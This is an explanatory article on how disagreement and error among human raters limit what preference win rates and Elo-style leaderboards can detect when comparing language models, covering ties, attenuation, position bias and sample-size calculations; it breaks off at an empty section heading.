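# How human disagreement limits what preference win rates can detect

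## What a preference win rate measures and how it is computed

A preference win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's. Developers of large language models rely on it for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a summary or a cover letter. Companies use win rates to choose between candidate versions of a model, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

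People who judge the same two answers often choose differently, partly because of carelessness and partly because their tastes differ. Both causes affect how small a difference between two models a win rate can detect, and what the win rate means.

### From prompt to vote

The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that UC Berkeley researchers opened in 2023 and later turned into a company. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the voting process. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has selected, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for a few turns before pressing one of four buttons to choose either model as the winner, declare a tie, or reject both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote.

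Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, favored comparisons over marks out of ten because they reasoned that a large crowd of strangers would never share one grading standard. Later evidence supports their reasoning, since voters' standards shifted while their comparisons held steady. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that did not change, and in the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Yet the stronger model's share of decisive judgments, those in which the voter names a winner, showed no trend in 2024.

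Arena's rater pool, the population its judges come from, is self-selected. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Voters are unpaid and bring their own prompts, and LMArena (the company's earlier name) told them they need not vote when unsure. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has discarded votes from users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, which it converts into comparisons. From these converted votes it drops the skipped ones, so every remaining judgment has a winner, and it corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

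A paid study specifies most of what Arena leaves open. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model of that name, describes one such procedure. Cohere's annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch so that they would be new to competing models, and the company kept about 800: 350 general, 150 on reasoning and 300 on code. For each prompt, an annotator sees two answers in shuffled order, scores each from 1 to 5, and can mark common faults. The annotator then states a preference on a five-step scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". About 65 annotators contribute to one run.

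Cohere preferred its own annotators to Arena for internal use because a new model often needs thousands of Arena votes before its score settles, and because visitors' prompts tend to be about simple topics. Cohere also trained its annotators to assess accuracy, instruction following and style with business use in mind, while Arena visitors choose the answer that suits their own needs. A 55% win rate from Cohere's annotators and one from Arena are therefore averages over different people, prompts and criteria.

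### The win rate and the preference margin

Cohere computes the win rate with the usual formula, in which a tie counts as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The company counts "much better" and "slightly better" the same because it found that a rate computed over all five steps ranked the models in the same order. Subtracting one half from the win rate gives the preference margin, δ, which is zero when neither model is preferred over the other.

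Suppose 800 comparisons yield 360 wins, 160 ties and 280 losses. The win rate is (360 + 80) / 800 = 55%, so δ is 0.05. Dropping the ties gives 360 / 640 = 56.25%. The margin with ties equals the margin without them multiplied by the share of votes that are not ties, here 0.0625 × 0.8 = 0.05. Published margins are often about this size or smaller. Cohere's annotators gave Command A a win rate of 50.4% against OpenAI's GPT-4o on general prompts and 46.8% on code, though its win rate against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on general prompts was 68.8%.

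Counting a tie as half a win makes sense if ties mean that the models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that they do. In three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% of comparisons ended in a draw. The researchers had a language model grade 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Rating systems that ignored draws when updating scores also predicted outcomes better, by a relative 1–3%. That gain is small and the difficulty grades came from a model, but the results suggest that adding easy prompts to a study will pull its win rate towards 50% even if neither model changes.

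The "both are bad" button has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that voters increasingly chose it instead of picking a winner, so counting these votes as ties would make the margin between two models shrink over time even if neither model changed.

### Hidden quality, Bradley–Terry scores and Elo points

To get from votes to a statement about models, analysts assume that each answer has a quality which the voter sees imperfectly. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone put this into mathematics in 1927. Each object has a fixed position s on a scale, and each time a person judges it, the impression lands above or below that position by a random error e. The person then picks whichever object made the better impression, so A wins when s_A + e_A is greater than s_B + e_B. If the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation σ, then

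P(A preferred) = Φ( (s_A − s_B) / (σ√2) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With a gap of half a standard deviation, A wins about 64% of the time. If σ doubles and the gap stays put, A wins about 57%. A win rate thus measures a difference in quality relative to the error in judging it, and the same 64% could come from careful raters who see a small gap or careless ones who see a large gap.

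Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians, worked in 1952 with a closely related curve that is easier to compute. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one score θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Software then searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) follows the common convention of entering a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every θ does not change any prediction.

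Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each with its own win rate. The Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 49 free parameters and can predict the result for two models that have rarely been compared, but it assumes that one number per model is enough. Arena samples pairs with new and leading models more often, so it reweights the votes to keep this uneven sampling from biasing the scores.

Leaderboards usually print these scores in Elo points, after the chess rating system of Arpad Elo. The curve is the same one with a stretched axis: an Elo rating R is θ multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, plus an arbitrary constant. In Elo points,

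P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, note.

| Elo lead | Odds | Win rate | Margin δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% | 0.01 |
| 34 | 1.22 to 1 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% | 0.14 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 0.41 |

When two models are nearly evenly matched, seven Elo points correspond to about one percentage point of win rate, so a leaderboard gap that looks large can reflect a mild preference. In the sample output for *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboards, the first model is rated 63 points above the tenth, which implies that it would win about 59% of their matchups.

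On leaderboards, "Elo" now usually refers to the rating scale rather than the procedure chess uses to update ratings. In chess, each game changes a player's rating by K × (result − expected result), where K is a chosen step size, so later games can count more than earlier ones. That suits players whose skill changes, but a fixed language model doesn't change. Boubdir and colleagues reshuffled 1,000 simulated results between two models. When the true win rate was close to 50%, ratings from a single ordering could be too unstable to tell the models apart, and they became stable only when averaged over at least 100 orderings. Arena first reported Elo scores of this kind, then switched to Bradley–Terry scores, which it fits to all the votes at once.

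### Agreement between raters

A win rate pools votes across items, where an item is one prompt and its two answers, so it doesn't show whether two people would have chosen the same winner on the same item. Raw agreement measures this as the fraction of items on which two raters give the same verdict. When the raters are drawn at random from the pool and the verdict is a choice of winner, the long-run value of that fraction is the agreement rate. The agreement rate also helps determine the noise ceiling, which is the best score anything could reach against those judgments.

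Raw agreement has a well-known weakness. Two people who both nearly always choose model A will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect if each rater kept the same overall proportions of A and B but spread them over the items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Take these invented votes by two raters on 100 items:

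| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 82 | 8 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 8 | 2 |

The raters agree on 84 of the 100 items. But each chooses A 90% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If the 84 agreements had been split evenly, with 42 for A and 42 for B, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68.

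The votes in the table still carry information. Both raters prefer A by nine to one, and the 90% win rate records that correctly. The low kappa shows that they scarcely agree about *which* items are the exceptions. In the evenly split case, they agree well about individual items, and the win rate is exactly 50%. Kappa and the win rate therefore measure different things, and neither can substitute for the other.

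Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction to any number of raters and to studies where some raters skip some items. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed within items and D_e is the disagreement expected if judgments were paired at random from the whole pool. For the table above, alpha is 0.12.

Reported agreement also depends heavily on how ties are treated. Kargi and Salinas compared human votes from Arena with the verdicts of eight judge models, which are language models used in place of human raters. When ties counted as a third possible verdict, raw agreement ranged from 43.8% to 48.5% and kappa from about 0.15 to 0.23. In comparisons where the judge and the human both picked a winner, they agreed 71.9–77.5% of the time. Cohere reported 77.7% agreement between a panel of judge models and human raters on safety comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55.

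Each of these statistics requires at least two judgments of the same item. Arena's ordinary votes provide only one, because the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. A million such votes can give a very precise win rate without showing how often a second person would have voted the same way.

### Three kinds of limit

Whether more votes help depends on the source of the disagreement. Random variation from momentary slips and the choice of prompts averages out as judgments accumulate, but more votes from the same people don't remove the effect of their stable preferences. If a study's 65 annotators happen to like long answers more than the public does, another 10,000 judgments from them will measure those 65 people's preferences more precisely, and only new raters can bring the win rate closer to the public's. Averaging creates other limits that remain however many people vote.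 A 50% win rate can come from a population that is indifferent between two models or from one that is split between firm, opposite views. A rate pooled over all prompts can hide that one model writes better code and the other better prose. Majorities may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores can rank the three models in a way that fits the votes.

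## How random rater error shrinks the measured gap

Suppose raters know which answer they prefer but sometimes press the wrong button. On each judgment they reverse their choice with probability ε, whichever model it favours. Model A then collects a vote in two ways: the rater prefers A and votes correctly, or prefers B and slips. If error-free raters would give A a win rate of p, the observed win rate is

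p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

Writing p as ½ + δ and simplifying gives

observed win rate = ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ

so random reversals multiply the preference margin by 1 − 2ε. Statisticians call this attenuation, the shrinking of a measured difference towards zero because the measurements contain random error. The slips don't favour either model, yet they don't cancel, because the better model has more wins to lose. With ε = 0.2, a model that deserves 70 wins out of 100 loses 14 of them and picks up 6 of its opponent's 30, which leaves it with 62.

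Extra votes reduce the scatter around that 62% but don't move it back to 70%. The smaller margin also takes more votes to detect. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) calculates that 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting a real difference) at the usual 5% significance level takes about 2.63/δ² decisive judgments, where δ is the win rate's margin over 50%. A 70% win rate, with a margin of 0.20, therefore needs about 66 judgments, and a 62% win rate, with a margin of 0.12, needs about 183.

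| Reversal rate ε | Margin multiplied by | Observed win rate (error-free: 70%) | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70% | 66 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 68% | 81 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 66% | 103 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 62% | 183 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 58% | 411 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 54% | 1,644 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for people who train models on preference votes that an ε of 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. It also gives a correction that subtracts the expected effect of the reversed votes and divides by 1 − 2ε. The same division works for a win rate. At ε = 0.2, (0.62 − 0.50) / 0.6 recovers the margin of 0.20. It does not recover the lost power, because it scales the margin and its standard error equally. With 183 votes, the observed margin of 12 points has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and dividing by 0.6 turns these into 20 and 6. The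 correction also requires an estimate of ε, and it is undefined at ε = 0.5 because 1 − 2ε is zero.

Random error shrinks the measured size of a preference long before it changes the direction. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) shows this with reward models, which learn from human votes to predict which answer people will prefer. When the paper deliberately flipped some of the training votes, the models' performance was fairly robust, but the probability they gave the winning answer moved towards 0.5.

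### Spearman's correction

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the general effect in 1904. Random error weakens the correlation between two measurements, and Spearman proposed to recover the error-free correlation by dividing:

r_true = r_observed / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same things.

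A win rate fits this formula exactly if the study randomizes which answer appears on the left. Each item is scored +1 if model A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and each vote is scored +1 for left and −1 for right. The correlation between the two scores is 2δ. A's position is known without error, so its reliability is 1. If raters judged every item twice with independent slips, their two sets of votes would correlate at (1 − 2ε)², and the square root of this reliability, 1 − 2ε, is the attenuation factor. With ε = 0.2, the votes have a reliability of 0.36, so Spearman's formula divides the observed correlation by 0.6.

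### Quality in units of rater error

A constant ε is a simplification, because people reverse a close call more easily than a clear one. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models allow for this by placing the error in the rater's impression of each answer, where it changes the winner only if it is larger than the gap in quality. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the Bradley–Terry version with an explicit noise scale q:

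P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)/q)

Raising q moves the probability towards one half. As with Thurstone's σ, votes determine only the ratio of the quality gap to the error. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) states that, in Thurstone's model, multiplying all the qualities by t and all the error variances by t² leaves the probability of every vote unchanged.

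Software that fits Bradley–Terry scores resolves the ambiguity by setting q to 1, so it measures quality in units of each rater pool's own error. Suppose hurried raters have twice the error of careful ones, and each group judges a different pair of models to be 50 Elo points apart, a 57% win rate. The quality gap between the hurried raters' pair is twice as large, and careful raters would have put it at 100 points, a 64% win rate. Two leaderboards with different voters can therefore show the same Elo gap when the quality gaps differ. So can two categories of one leaderboard if noise varies with the prompt, as Khorasani and colleagues expect, for example when a task is unclear. They also show that a single comparison is not enough to estimate a prompt's noise scale, and most prompts in their training data have only one.

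Reversed votes and blurred impressions look alike when models are close and quite different when they are far apart:

| Win rate from careful raters | With one vote in five reversed | With the noise scale doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 62% | 60% |
| 90% | 74% | 75% |
| 99% | 79% | 91% |

If raters reverse one vote in five, no model can have a win rate above 80%. The reversals also make Bradley–Terry predictions inaccurate. If careful raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. With one vote in five reversed, the first two figures fall to 74%, and Bradley–Terry now predicts 89% for A against C, but the actual figure would be 79%. The reversals therefore compress large gaps on a leaderboard more than small ones.

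### Inattention and close calls

A rater who clicks without reading picks the right answer about half the time, so guessing on 40% of judgments shrinks the margin as much as reversing 20% of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information about a user, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. If all 151 had been guesses, keeping them would have cut the margin by 16% and raised the number of judgments needed by about 40%.

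If Arena's voters had grown more careless over time, the stronger model's share of decisive votes would have moved towards one half. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that this share stayed flat, which is evidence against growing carelessness. A steady level of carelessness would also leave the share flat, so the finding doesn't rule that out.

Some errors concern only the strength of a preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary labels, which may come from fatigue, misunderstanding or inattention, from labels that are one step too high or low on the scale. On Cohere's five-step scale, marking "slightly better" instead of "much better" doesn't change the win rate, but marking "tie" instead of "slightly better" removes half a win.

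Careful reading helps little when two answers are almost equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, and their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains models on judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. It simulates errors that become more frequent as the two strengths get closer, and describes this as more realistic than flipping labels at a uniform rate.

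Annotators can often tell apart two answers that received the same score. In the data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), they consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The score was too coarse to record these differences.

When a rater can't see a difference, the vote is random but not mistaken. If half the items in a study are toss-ups and A wins 70% of the rest, A's overall win rate is 60%. That is the correct average for those prompts and raters, and dividing it by an attenuation factor would exaggerate A's lead.

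Market researchers faced this problem long before language models. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on blind product tests, warned that people who cannot tell two products apart choose by chance. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's estimates the effect from a database of over 100 studies that gave respondents the same pair of products twice. On average, discarding about 80 inconsistent respondents from a sample of 250 left 170 who were as statistically efficient as 375 unscreened respondents. The attenuation formula gives almost the same gain. If 32% of respondents guess, the margin shrinks to 68% of its size, and the full sample is only as informative as 250 × 0.68² ≈ 116 people who don't guess. The remaining 170 are therefore 1.47 times as informative as the full sample, close to the ratio of 1.5 (375/250) from the studies.

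### Preference for the left or first answer

Some raters tend to pick the answer on one side of the screen. Suppose that in 10% of judgments the rater picks the left answer regardless of content. If model A always appears on the left and the two models are equally good, A wins 55% of the time, five points above even, purely because of its position. A larger study would make the 55% estimate more precise without removing the bias.

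Random ordering removes this false margin, because A then gains as many votes on the left as it loses on the right. Cohere shuffles its answers for this reason, and so does Copilot Arena, an extension for the VS Code editor that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other (*Copilot Arena*, 2025). But after shuffling, the 10% of votes that depend only on position still act as coin tosses. They shrink every real margin to 0.9 of its size and raise the number of judgments needed by 23%.

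Position bias could shrink the gap much less with the same overall share of left votes. Suppose instead that every rater leans slightly to the left, choosing the left answer 55% of the time when the two are equally good. The leaning decides only the closest calls. In the Bradley–Terry model, with shuffling, it shrinks small margins by about 1%. The overall share of left votes is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell how much noise position adds.

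Human position bias appears modest in the available data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, and suggests that recency may have influenced annotators or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If the difference came entirely from people who always picked the second response, they would account for about one judgment in twenty, and a study that shuffled the order of responses would need about 11% more judgments to compensate. In a data set with randomized positions, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, though that average could hide some raters who favour the first response and others who favour the second.

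A better test shows raters the same pair in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model answers in many languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the order swapped, and its human raters were over 90% consistent on average. If a rater errs independently on each vote with probability ε, two votes match with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), so 90% consistency corresponds to an ε of about 0.05. If raters remembered their first answer, the true ε would be higher than this estimate.

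Researchers can also filter the votes. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used Copilot Arena records only when the programmer had accepted the second completion, since someone who accepts the first may never have looked at the second. This removes votes from people who accept the first completion by habit, but it also removes every careful vote for the first completion.

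### What a tie does to the margin

A tie button gives undecided raters an alternative to guessing. Counting a tie as half a win gives the same expected margin as making those raters toss a coin, but without the added randomness. In the earlier example of 800 comparisons, 160 of them ties, the margin of 5 points has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If raters had tossed coins for those 160 ties, the expected margin would still be 5 points, but the standard error would be about 1.8.

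Dropping the ties raises the margin to 6.25 points and the standard error to about 2.0. The margin is about 3.2 standard errors whether ties are dropped or counted as half, so the evidence that A is better is nearly the same. Lee discards ties and finds that other ways of coding them shrink the margin and raise the number of judgments needed. When ties count as half, much of that increase arises because the formula 2.63/δ² assumes that every vote is a win or a loss. Once the calculation allows for the smaller spread of the votes, both methods need about 840 comparisons in this example, counting the ties.

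Two classic extensions of the Bradley–Terry model predict how often ties will occur. Both replace each score θ with a strength π = e^θ and add a parameter ν for the tendency to tie. Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that the rater declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold, which gives

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)

P(B wins) = π_B / (νπ_A + π_B)

with ties making up the rest. Davidson (1970) makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

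P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_Aπ_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

Suppose A is twice as strong as B, and two equal models would tie a third of the time.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 50% | 30% | 20% | 65% | 71% |
| Davidson | 45% | 32% | 23% | 61% | 67% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would win 67% of comparisons if ties weren't allowed. Dropping ties gives the same figure under Davidson's assumptions but a higher one under Rao and Kupper's, because in their model raters call the closest comparisons ties, which leaves the clearer ones.

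Neither model describes Arena's ties well. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% when they fitted the two models to tie outcomes. When they let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of language models, the errors fell by a factor of about 100.

Tang and colleagues go further and argue that a draw mostly reflects the prompt, as the higher draw rates on easy and objective questions suggest. They controlled for using less data by leaving out the same number of votes at random instead of the draws, which barely improved predictions. The gap between the models' ratings affected the chance of a draw only in the tenth of comparisons where it was largest, and there draws were just 4–11% less likely.

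That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classic models predict that ordinary rating gaps have only a small effect on the tie rate. If equal models tie a third of the time, the Rao–Kupper formula still gives 31% ties at a gap of 100 Elo points and 25% at 200. Lee also found that ties were concentrated among pairs with small margins. The results on easy and objective prompts support the argument better, and they mean that a high tie rate alone does not show that two models are equally good.

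### Preferences between identical products

Conversely, a firm choice does not necessarily mean that two things differ. Food researchers have measured how often people state a preference between two samples of the same product, called a "placebo" pair. *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003) tested over 2,000 consumers this way. When given identical potato chips and a single "no preference" option, about 70% still said they preferred one of the samples, wherever that option stood on the answer sheet.

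Offering two or three versions of "no preference" raised its share to as much as 60%, and Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) again found that a majority reported false preferences, this time for chips, orange juice and cookies. Asking people how much they liked each sample produced somewhat fewer false preferences than asking which they preferred, so part of the apparent preference comes from asking people to state one.

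False preferences that split evenly shrink the real winner's lead without creating a false winner. Another article in Quirk's works through a test in which 60% of the people who respond to the products themselves prefer Brand A. Adding respondents who choose by presentation order, or who state preferences between identical samples, cuts Brand A's lead from 20 points to 14.

Such respondents are hard to spot in a single test. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) gave 90 consumers two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks under three test procedures. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" under any of them, and even people who were consistent within one procedure contradicted themselves in another. The group still preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues,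 2011) describes using placebo pairs to find and exclude people who avoid the "no preference" option. *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) fits a Thurstone model to placebo and real pairs together to estimate the response bias.

Raters would immediately notice if two chatbot answers were identical. The closest substitute is a pair of answers from the same model to the same prompt. These differ in wording and sometimes in quality, so a rater may have a real reason to prefer one. Such pairs could still show how often raters pick a winner when neither model is better.

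A placebo baseline can also help interpret a 50% win rate. Consumers comparing two identical products might choose each one 35% of the time and have no preference 30% of the time. If a real pair then splits 45–45 with only 10% undecided, that suggests people can taste the difference and disagree about which is better. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) caution that the baseline varies between product categories, and that an earlier test of this kind raised too many false alarms unless the baseline came from a very large sample.

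## How many judgments it takes to separate two models

Suppose n raters each vote once on their own prompt, with no ties, and each prefers model A with probability ½ + δ. When δ is small, each vote has a standard deviation of about ½, so the observed win rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points with 100 votes and 0.5 points with 10,000.

A test at significance level α reports a difference when the observed margin exceeds z₁₋α/₂ standard errors, where z_q is the point with a share q of the standard normal curve below it. At the usual 5% level that threshold is 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed with probability 1 − β (its power), the true margin must lie another z₁₋β standard errors above the threshold, which is 1.28 for 90% power. The smallest margin that n votes can reliably detect is therefore

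δ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / (2√n)

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4δ²)

With 5% significance and 90% power, the two z values add up to 3.24, which gives the 2.63/δ² used in the previous section.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power | Votes for 90% power at 1% significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 | 37,200 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,910 | 6,570 | 9,300 |
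| 55% | 35 | 785 | 1,051 | 1,488 |
| 60% | 70 | 196 | 263 | 372 |
| 70% | 147 | 49 | 66 | 93 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Random rater error increases the number further. If raters reverse one vote in five, a 51% win rate becomes 50.6% and takes about 73,000 votes to detect instead of 26,300. As long as the errors are independent and raters do better than chance, some number of votes will always be enough. Doubling the 26,300 votes in the first row raises the power from 90% to 99.6%, so Lee's claim that detectability "saturates" when margins are small is misleading for independent votes.

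Lee calculates how shared errors affect the number of votes needed to separate two models at a 55% win rate, assuming every pair of votes has the same small correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.0001, the number rises from 1,051 to 1,174. At ρ = 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

A study with too few votes can miss a real difference between two models or exaggerate it. Suppose the true win rate is 52% and the study collects 500 votes. It has about a 14% chance of a significant result, so it will usually fail to detect the difference. For a result to be significant, the observed win rate must be at least 4.4 points from 50%, more than twice the true gap of 2 points. Dallas Card and colleagues warned about underpowered experiments in language research in 2020, before chatbots made win rates common.

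### Lee's evidence from Arena and MT-Bench

Lee applied the formula to public votes from Chatbot Arena and from MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 multi-turn questions for which expert annotators judged the models' answers. In the Arena data, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes each. MT-Bench supplied 15 pairs.

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin (votes for 90% power) | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
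| 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
| Pairs within 10 points of even | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Median margin of those pairs | 0.072 (506) | 0.037 (1,878) |

Most of the Arena pairs were lopsided, with a median win rate of 82%, and a few dozen votes would reveal a difference that large. The six close pairs needed about 500 votes each. They made up 17.6% of the 34 pairs, but so small a sample is compatible with a long-run share of about 8% to 34%.

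Lee concludes that curated benchmarks produce larger margins than open-ended voting and so make differences easier to detect. The margins in the table don't support this, since MT-Bench has the smaller margin in every row. The data can't establish the reverse either, because Lee's 95% intervals for the median margin overlap, running from 0.18 to 0.40 on MT-Bench and from 0.22 to 0.37 on Arena.

Another of Lee's comparisons does favour MT-Bench. With 50 randomly sampled votes per pair, the median margin was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. But the median margins in the table would give about 4.9 on MT-Bench and 5.9 on Arena, so this comparison presumably uses a different set of pairs.

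Lee also analyzed images and code. In Pick-a-Pic, a set of human choices between generated images, 14.2% of comparisons were within 10 points of an even split. In BigCodeArena, where voters can run the code that two models wrote, 41% of model pairs were that close. Both analyses included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. Ten votes give a standard error of 16 points, which is too large to distinguish a close contest from a clear one, so these percentages are not comparable with Arena's 17.6%.

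The same problem affects Lee's advice to estimate δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and put it into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, which implies a full study of 731 votes. But the 95% interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, the study needs 66 votes, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to find. It is safer to decide beforehand what margin would matter and calculate the number of votes from that.

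### What one vote per prompt can reveal

Lee splits the variation in votes into variation between prompts and variation within prompts to explain why margins might differ between Arena and MT-Bench. The median variance between prompts is 0.102 for Arena and 0.066 for MT-Bench, while the median variance within prompts is 0.000 for Arena and 0.015 for MT-Bench. Arena's variance between prompts is about 1.5 times MT-Bench's, which Lee interprets as evidence that curated prompts reduce noise.

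The within-prompt variance is zero because more than 99.9% of Arena's prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models, so almost none could show disagreement. It doesn't mean that two people never disagree about the same pair of answers. With a single vote, a prompt's win rate is always 0% or 100%, so the calculation assigns all the variation to prompts. The variance of such votes is p(1 − p), where p is the overall win rate, so a variance of 0.102 corresponds to a win rate of about 88%.

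These votes could arise in two ways. Everyone might agree that A is better on 88% of prompts and B on the other 12%, or every prompt might divide people 88 to 12. Only a second vote on the same item can distinguish the two. Lee checked for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost no change in the standard errors, but for the same reason, this check could hardly have found a larger change.

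A related difficulty with Lee's theory is that its null hypothesis differs from that of a win-rate test. Lee's is that raters have no preference on *any* prompt (δ = 0 everywhere), while a win-rate test's is that their *average* preference is zero. Suppose A wins 70% of coding comparisons, B wins 70% of writing comparisons, and the study has equal numbers of each. The average win rate is exactly 50%, and collecting more votes won't change it. Lee's null hypothesis is still false, and about 66 votes on either type of prompt would be enough to reject it.

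The theory measures the available evidence by adding up δ² over the votes, which ignores the direction of each preference. If half of all prompts favour A by 75 to 25, half favour B by the same amount, and nobody knows which are which, then collecting one vote per prompt gives results that look exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The sum of δ² grows with every vote, but no test could detect a preference. The test in Lee's proof avoids this problem because it takes the margin on every prompt as known in advance. The formula 2.63/δ² doesn't depend on this part of the theory, because it concerns only the average win rate.

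Lee then asks whether a study can use fewer votes by concentrating on the most revealing types of prompt. In the main theorem, Lee proves that no plan does substantially better in the worst case than proportional allocation, which gives each type votes according to its share of the evaluation. In the worst case used in the proof, the models differ only on the type that the study has sampled least relative to its share, and proportional allocation leaves no type undersampled in this way.

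Lee concludes that changing how votes are allocated across prompts can't help when the difference between the models is spread evenly over them. That is true, but for a simpler reason than Lee gives. If every type of prompt shows the same margin, a vote is equally informative on any of them.

When a few prompt types account for most of the difference between two models, a two-stage plan can help. It collects a few votes on every type, then collects the remaining votes only on the 10–30% of types with the largest estimated margins. In Lee's simulations, this raised power when differences were concentrated in a few types and lowered it when they were even. When Lee replayed existing votes from Arena, with prompts grouped into coarse types such as language, the plan brought no gain on average. On MT-Bench it raised mean power from 6.7% to 8.1%, but both figures are barely above the 5% that a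 test would reach if the models were equal. The plan also changes what the study measures, from the win rate over the original prompt mix to the win rate over the prompts where the two models differ most.

### The top of the Arena leaderboard

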